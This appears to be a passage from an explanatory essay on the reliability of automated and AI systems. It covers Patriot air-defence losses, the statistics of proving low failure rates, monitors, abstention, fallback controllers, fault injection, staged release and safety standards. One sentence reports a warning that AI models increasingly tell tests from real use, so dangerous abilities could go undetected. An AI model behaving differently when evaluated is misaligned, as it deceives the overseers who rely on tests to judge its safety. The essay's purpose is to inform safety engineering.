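Amodei's claim is plausible for general-purpose models, whose behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict even in customer service. But weapons that use other kinds of AI aren't necessarily as unreliable. A program that only keeps a camera pointed at a tank has a much narrower job, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly.

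### The case for automated weapons

Some specialists think public debate concentrates on the wrong dangers. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from the American research centre CNA that gives his own views, Lewis (2018) argues that common fears either depend on technology that doesn't exist or leave out how armed forces use weapons. Commanders set a weapon's targets and limits, lawyers review it, and investigators look into its mistakes. Lewis therefore rates the risk from these concerns as low. He compares focusing on them to the oil company BP's rule that employees put lids on their coffee cups, which did nothing to prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

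The Patriot losses partly support Lewis. Their causes included missing codes and radios, unsuitable training, and rules that permitted a launch, rather than a system escaping control and seeking out aircraft. Lewis also warns that armed forces may neglect such risks while they concentrate on developing the weapon itself. But a larger process protects people only if it is working where the weapon is, and the crew that shot down the Tornado could barely communicate with the elaborate chain of command it belonged to.

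Lewis also argues that a machine's ability to tell soldiers from civilians should be judged for each setting rather than in general. A machine may easily distinguish a very fast missile from an airliner but be unable to tell an insurgent from a farmer with a gun. He would certify a weapon only for settings in which it can make the distinction, and says that existing technology can already do so in air defence, where it can recognise some targets by how they move.

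Certifying a weapon only for specific conditions is sensible, but Patriot's shooting down of a British Tornado shows how hard this is to do. Patriot used movement to recognise missiles, and the Tornado moved like one on a normal approach. A certificate for "air defence" would have been far too broad. It would have had to specify the enemy missiles, the amount of friendly traffic and the working radio links required. Somebody would also have had to notice that the battery had arrived in Kuwait without some of its equipment.

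Lewis's remaining argument is about the standard these weapons should meet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that they must be perfect, on the grounds that human soldiers would not target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers did kill civilians by mistake in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. He prefers a test proposed by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which a machine has to pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. A machine that saved money or protected its own side's troops would still fail this test if it moved the danger onto the local population.

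Automated weapons should be compared with people, since the alternative to a machine's error is often a human one. In 2003, besides the two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one. The comparison is fair only if people and machines face the same conditions, including an opponent who is trying to cause mistakes. It should also treat the software and its operators as one system. In the Tornado case, the software proposed the target and a person who had learned to trust it agreed, so it makes little sense to blame either alone.

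There is also no single number to compare. Patriot engaged every missile that threatened the areas it defended, but nearly a fifth of its engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, though it shot down hardly any of the friendly aircraft that flew. Someone could call it excellent or unacceptable depending on which figure they chose. Simply declaring a weapon "reliable" or "unreliable", as both sides of the Anthropic dispute could have been tempted to do, is therefore open to fair objection. An army can still measure reliability if it decides before testing which errors matter, such as friendly aircraft lost per 10,000 flights and missiles missed per 100, and how many of each it will accept.

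Of the arguments for automation, speed is the hardest to answer. Hawley is among the sharpest critics of how the Army used Patriot, but he says a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles. People approving each shot would soon be overwhelmed. Operators who trust the system too little can also cause deaths, because a single missed missile can kill many people. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, though the cause was a software timing error rather than cautious operators.

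Automatic fire is justified when threats are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but that was not obviously true in either of the 2003 losses. The Ministry of Defence thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. An army could therefore require human approval before firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles and keep automatic fire for ballistic ones. That rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile. To prevent that loss, the crews would have needed a quick way to check that the missile existed.

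## Testing for the unexpected and limiting the damage

A quick check that the missile existed could have saved the F/A-18 even if nobody had found the fault behind the false track. Such safeguards matter because a long run of successful tests is much weaker evidence against rare failures than it seems.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is

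(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such sets of *n* trials. A helpline that handles 300 test calls without a failure could still fail on nearly 1 call in 100. With one failure in *n* trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

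Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

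The figure has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 273 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components. That standard would cut the distance a car must drive without a death to about 63 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass half the time. Injury rates are far easier to test because injuries are more common. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for 95 percent confidence.

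A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and researchers will then have to estimate its death rate. To get within 20 percent, they would need data on about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Waymo was driving 2 million miles a week in 2025 and would take about 85 years to cover that distance. Even 273 million miles would take it more than two and a half years, and it reached that pace only because regulators had already let it carry passengers.

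Aviation has a much harder target: Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this number from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each one may occur at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that rate. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take over 340 years to complete it.

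Engineers therefore combine tests with analysis. With 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, they can show that one unit fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If an accident requires two such units to fail in the same hour, and they fail independently, the calculated rate is less than once in 10 billion hours. But the units may not fail independently if they run the same software. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, treats failures with a common cause separately and refers to a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

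The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examined records of when test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce, and Pony AI's was about three times. If failures always came in pairs, a clean run would limit the rate of pairs to 3/*n*, and so the failure rate only to 6/*n*.

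Clustering also affects claims of progress. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to use that resembles the tests. A million miles without a failure in Phoenix are almost no evidence of how a self-driving car will perform in snow. General-purpose AI can also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

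### Where the failures come from

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses inside its operating envelope and once in ten outside it, and one use in a thousand falls outside. Its overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000101

The overall rate is about one failure in 10,000 uses, and 99 percent of the failures happen outside the envelope. If testers stay inside it, three million trials without a failure will correctly give them an upper limit of one in a million for the failure rate there, but the rate in actual use will be a hundred times higher.

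Adding a monitor that recognises 90 percent of cases outside expected conditions and stops the system safely lowers the failure rate to about 1.1 in 100,000. If the monitor also stops the system in 1 percent of normal cases, about 92 percent of its alarms will be false, because normal cases are much more common.

| Version | Failures per million uses | Alarms per million uses | Share of alarms that are false |
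|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 101 | 0 | – |
| Ten times better inside the envelope, no monitor | 100 | 0 | – |
| Monitor catches 90% of outside cases, stops 1% of normal ones | 11 | 10,890 | 92% |
| Monitor catches 99% of outside cases, stops 10% of normal ones | 2 | 100,890 | 99% |

The monitor can be worth using despite its high share of false alarms. It raises about 121 alarms for each failure it prevents, which is acceptable if an alarm requires only a phone call and a failure would kill someone. The stricter monitor prevents nine more failures but raises 90,000 more alarms, or 10,000 for each additional failure prevented. If a person has to answer every alarm, the stricter setting may also produce more alarms than the staff can handle.

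The calculation assumes that the monitor misses outside cases at random. In a million uses, there are 1,000 outside cases. The first monitor misses 100 of these, and the system alone would fail on 100 of the 1,000. If the monitor misses the same 100 cases that the system fails on, it prevents none of the failures. This could happen if the monitor and the system share a camera or were trained on the same pictures. A monitor's catch rate therefore matters most on the cases where the system fails.

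### Restricting the envelope

The simplest countermeasure is to use the system less where it might fail. If the owner in the example reduces outside use from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the failure rate falls to 1.1 in 100,000, just as it does with the first monitor, but without alarms. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off fast roads that might flood.

A restriction needs a boundary that somebody can state and check before the system reaches it, such as "no driving above 40 mph in heavy rain" rather than "no driving in confusing roadworks". The owner also has to accept the lost business, and may be tempted to lift the restriction once the record looks good, even though the restriction is why the record improved.

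Combining a restriction with the monitor would in theory cut the rate to about two in a million. The actual reduction will probably be smaller, because the restriction removes the cases outside expected conditions that people can easily describe and leaves the monitor to catch the strange ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs usually checks either whether the model's confidence is low or whether the input is far from the training examples. To measure distance for pictures, a model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the detector raises an alarm if the list is too far from those of familiar pictures. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many familiar pictures they are willing to reject.

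Researchers often compare detectors at a setting that rejects 5 percent of familiar inputs. In the example, even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input at that setting would raise about 50 false alarms for each true one. A detector can therefore score well in a research comparison, where unfamiliar pictures may be as common as familiar ones, and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

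*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a classifier's own signals to detect unfamiliar inputs has a basic flaw. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that has a feature it uses to separate the two. It may also be unsure about an ordinary cat that looks a bit like a dog. In the paper's experiments, larger models and more data didn't remove the problem. The argument applies only to detectors built from the classifier itself, so it doesn't rule out using a separate model or sensor.

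Detectors work better when engineers know which signal precedes a failure. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of long conversations in which users pressured a language model. A sudden change in meaning sharply raised the risk that the model would contradict itself, and a statistical model could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer.

Lasting changes are also easier to detect than single strange events. Suppose a hospital's new scanner makes every image unfamiliar, and a detector raises an alarm on 90 percent of the new images and 1 percent of the old kind. If the hospital acts only after three alarms in a row, any three given images of the old kind will trigger a false response about once in a million times, while three new ones will trigger a correct response 73 percent of the time. This delays the hospital's response by only a few scans, but a self-driving car has to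 react to the first pedestrian it meets.

### Letting the system decline

Abstention means a system declines to answer or act when it is too unsure. This requires somewhere to send declined cases and a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Most agents lacked such a score on Rabanser and colleagues' airline tasks.

Training can discourage models from abstaining. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when it is only 5 percent sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers mostly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests work this way. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A nine-point penalty, for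 example, sets that threshold at 90 percent.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much accuracy can hide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46 percent of the questions it answered, so it still should have declined more often. Both models are now well out of date.

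*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should not have answered outright, such as ones that lacked a necessary fact or rested on a false premise. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Better instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. The decline in abstention fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since reasoning training usually rewards a final answer.

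Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system abstains for good reason. This is reasonable if the owner also reports how often the system abstains. Otherwise, a helpline that transferred every caller would look perfect.

### A simpler backup

When a task can't wait for a person, a simpler program can take over. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design. A complex controller does the work while its behaviour is safe, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes control before the system reaches a state it couldn't recover from. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which might be a learned model that nobody fully understands.

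Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and has a backup system that can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before braking. It will therefore stop in time if the monitor starts the switch before the clear road ahead shrinks to 50 metres, whatever the main software was doing.

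On packed snow, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 110 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false. The measurement of clear road could also be wrong. If the main software and the monitor both fail to detect a pedestrian because they share a camera, the backup will never take over. The monitor needs its own way of sensing danger, and engineers have to check its assumptions as carefully as its code.

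Switching early also has a drawback. A backup set for snow every day would keep the car 110 metres from everything, so the car could hardly drive in a city.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A system that abstains or switches to a simple backup often ends in a fallback state, such as a stopped car or a call transferred to a clerk. That state has to be safe in the conditions that triggered it, and the system has to be able to reach it using whatever still works. The state also has to stay safe if many units enter it at once, which was not true of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

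Some systems can't stop safely in the middle of a task. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and neither could the Ariane 5 rocket. A ventilator that shuts itself down may kill the patient. After a fault, these systems need enough working equipment to keep operating, even at reduced performance, until they finish the job or can stop safely. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine, for instance, can fly to an airport on the other.

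According to FAA guidance, the circumstances of an aircraft evacuation vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability of certain failures in evacuation equipment, so the agency accepts specific design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. Regulators could handle other unpredictable conditions the same way, by requiring a piece of equipment and testing that it works.

For software agents, undoing an action can serve as a fallback. An agent that edits a copy of a database can discard the copy if something goes wrong, but it can't recall a payment that has left the bank or an email that somebody has read. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions until the controls on them have been shown to work in real use. They also want a separate program, which the agent can't change or switch off, to check each action against what the user authorised.

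### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault, such as a lost connection or a false sensor reading, to see how the system responds. It is one way to produce rare conditions often enough to study them. In the earlier example, estimating the overall failure rate to within 20 percent by watching ordinary use would take 96 failures, or about 950,000 uses. If testers instead created 1,000 outside cases, they would see about 100 failures, enough to estimate the outside failure rate to within about 20 percent. They could then multiply that rate by the share of use that falls outside to estimate how often outside failures occur across all use.

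They would have done nearly a thousand times less testing, but their estimate of the failure rate would depend on two things the test can't measure: how often the system is used outside the envelope, and whether the created cases are as hard as the ones that occur naturally. If one use in 200 falls outside the envelope instead of one in 1,000, the real failure rate is about five times their estimate. Fault injection is therefore better evidence of how a system fails than of how often it fails.

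Faults can also spread from one part to another. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which researchers put errors into the parts of a driverless car's software that detect objects and work out the car's position. A model that let an error in one part trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated each part's errors as independent. Testing each part separately would have missed that effect.

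Testers should also break the monitor, the backup and the alarm. Knight Capital had warnings and limits, but no test had shown that they could stop an order. The main weakness of fault injection is that it only tests faults somebody has thought of. Testers could have cut power to the UK's main flight-planning computer every week and confirmed that the backup took over, but they still wouldn't have learned how both computers would handle two places called DVL.

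### Releasing in stages and counting incidents

Releasing a system in stages limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach, but a small stage can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 uses, a first stage of 1,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 uses. A stage also has to include the conditions that matter, so a summer release can't test how a car responds to ice.

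Pan and colleagues argue that safety evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. If every update restarted the count, a fleet that needed 273 million miles to demonstrate its death rate would have to drive for more than two years at Waymo's 2025 pace without a software change. No company would accept that, and it would delay repairs. Engineers therefore have to argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but Waymo's school-bus failures, which followed a change in prediction software, show that this argument can be wrong.

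Incident reports can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, but incident counts can mislead without data on how much each system was used. In the Californian data, Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Pan and colleagues say that collections of AI incidents generally lack such usage data. Counting exits from autonomous mode also misses dangerous behaviour that the person in the car failed to notice.

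People then have to act on what they learn. According to Woods, organisations dismiss surprises by blaming staff for departing from the rules, by calling such events rare, or by saying that past improvements have already made them less likely. The last two claims may be true in a particular case, but a manager who calls a failure rare should be able to say how many times the system met similar conditions without failing.

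### What standards ask for

ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when a system misjudges a situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways, even though nothing is broken. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the danger in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones so that they can deal with those too. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, since no search can show that they have found every hazardous situation.

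UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, but doesn't set a required number of test miles or a pass mark. It also requires the company to keep checking its claims after release. For example, if a safety case says that the car recognises closed lanes, the claim is false if the cars keep entering them, even if nobody is hurt. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. A company could also write a persuasive but flawed case, so the standard's effectiveness depends heavily on who reviews the argument.

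The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to perform consistently throughout their life and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no specific level of resilience and leaves that largely to technical standards.

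The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU rules, and the Act exempts purely military systems.

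Pan and colleagues propose that any claim of reliability should define a failure, specify the operating envelope and give the evidence, all for the version in use. "Our helpline is 99.9 percent reliable" does none of these. A better claim would be that version 4 handled 30,000 English-language calls about bills between March and June without changing the wrong account. If the calls were independent, the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the rate of wrong changes of one in 10,000 calls. Readers can also see from this claim that the company has no such evidence for calls in Spanish, calls about leaks or version 5.

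This is a proposal with worked examples, and Pan and colleagues don't show that companies that follow it have fewer failures. They say nobody has yet measured how much the controls they recommend for agents improve reliability in practice. A smaller, immediate benefit is that a buyer can compare the stated envelope with her own use and see which parts of that use the evidence doesn't cover.

### Whether caution costs lives

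Requiring more evidence can lead to deaths if it delays a system that is safer on average. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars could do a tenth of the driving at half the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths. The same issue arises with simpler automation, such as automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA has given carmakers two more years to include in new light vehicles. Potter reports that the rule would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

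*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, made the case for allowing driverless cars onto the road when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. In nearly all its scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The argument would be convincing if somebody knew that the cars were 10 percent safer, but nobody could have that evidence at release. Estimating a death rate even to within 10 percent takes about 384 deaths, or some 35 billion miles of driving.

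Staged release largely resolves this conflict. Suppose officials think a new driving system might have half the death rate of human drivers or twice that rate, and they can't tell which. If they let it do a tenth of American driving at once, it could prevent about 1,800 deaths in a year or cause about 3,700 extra. If they start with one mile in a thousand, the system would drive about 3.3 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause around 37 deaths over that distance, while the system would cause about 18 or about 73. A year would probably be enough to tell which, and the worst outcome would be some 37 extra deaths. The drawback is that a good system could have saved more lives that year if it had been used on other roads too. Officials could expand sooner if injury figures, which accumulate much faster, were clearly good.

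The objection therefore defeats a demand for statistical proof of a low death rate before any public use. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion, and recommended new testing methods and regulations that can change as evidence arrives. The objection is much weaker against limits on operating conditions, an independent monitor or a duty to publish miles along with crashes, since companies can operate while meeting these requirements. It barely applies to a test that takes a few weeks, like the ground simulation that would have exposed Ariane 5's fault.

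A city can also prepare for many cars failing at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, without delaying a fleet. It can hold an emergency exercise in one district while the cars carry passengers everywhere else.
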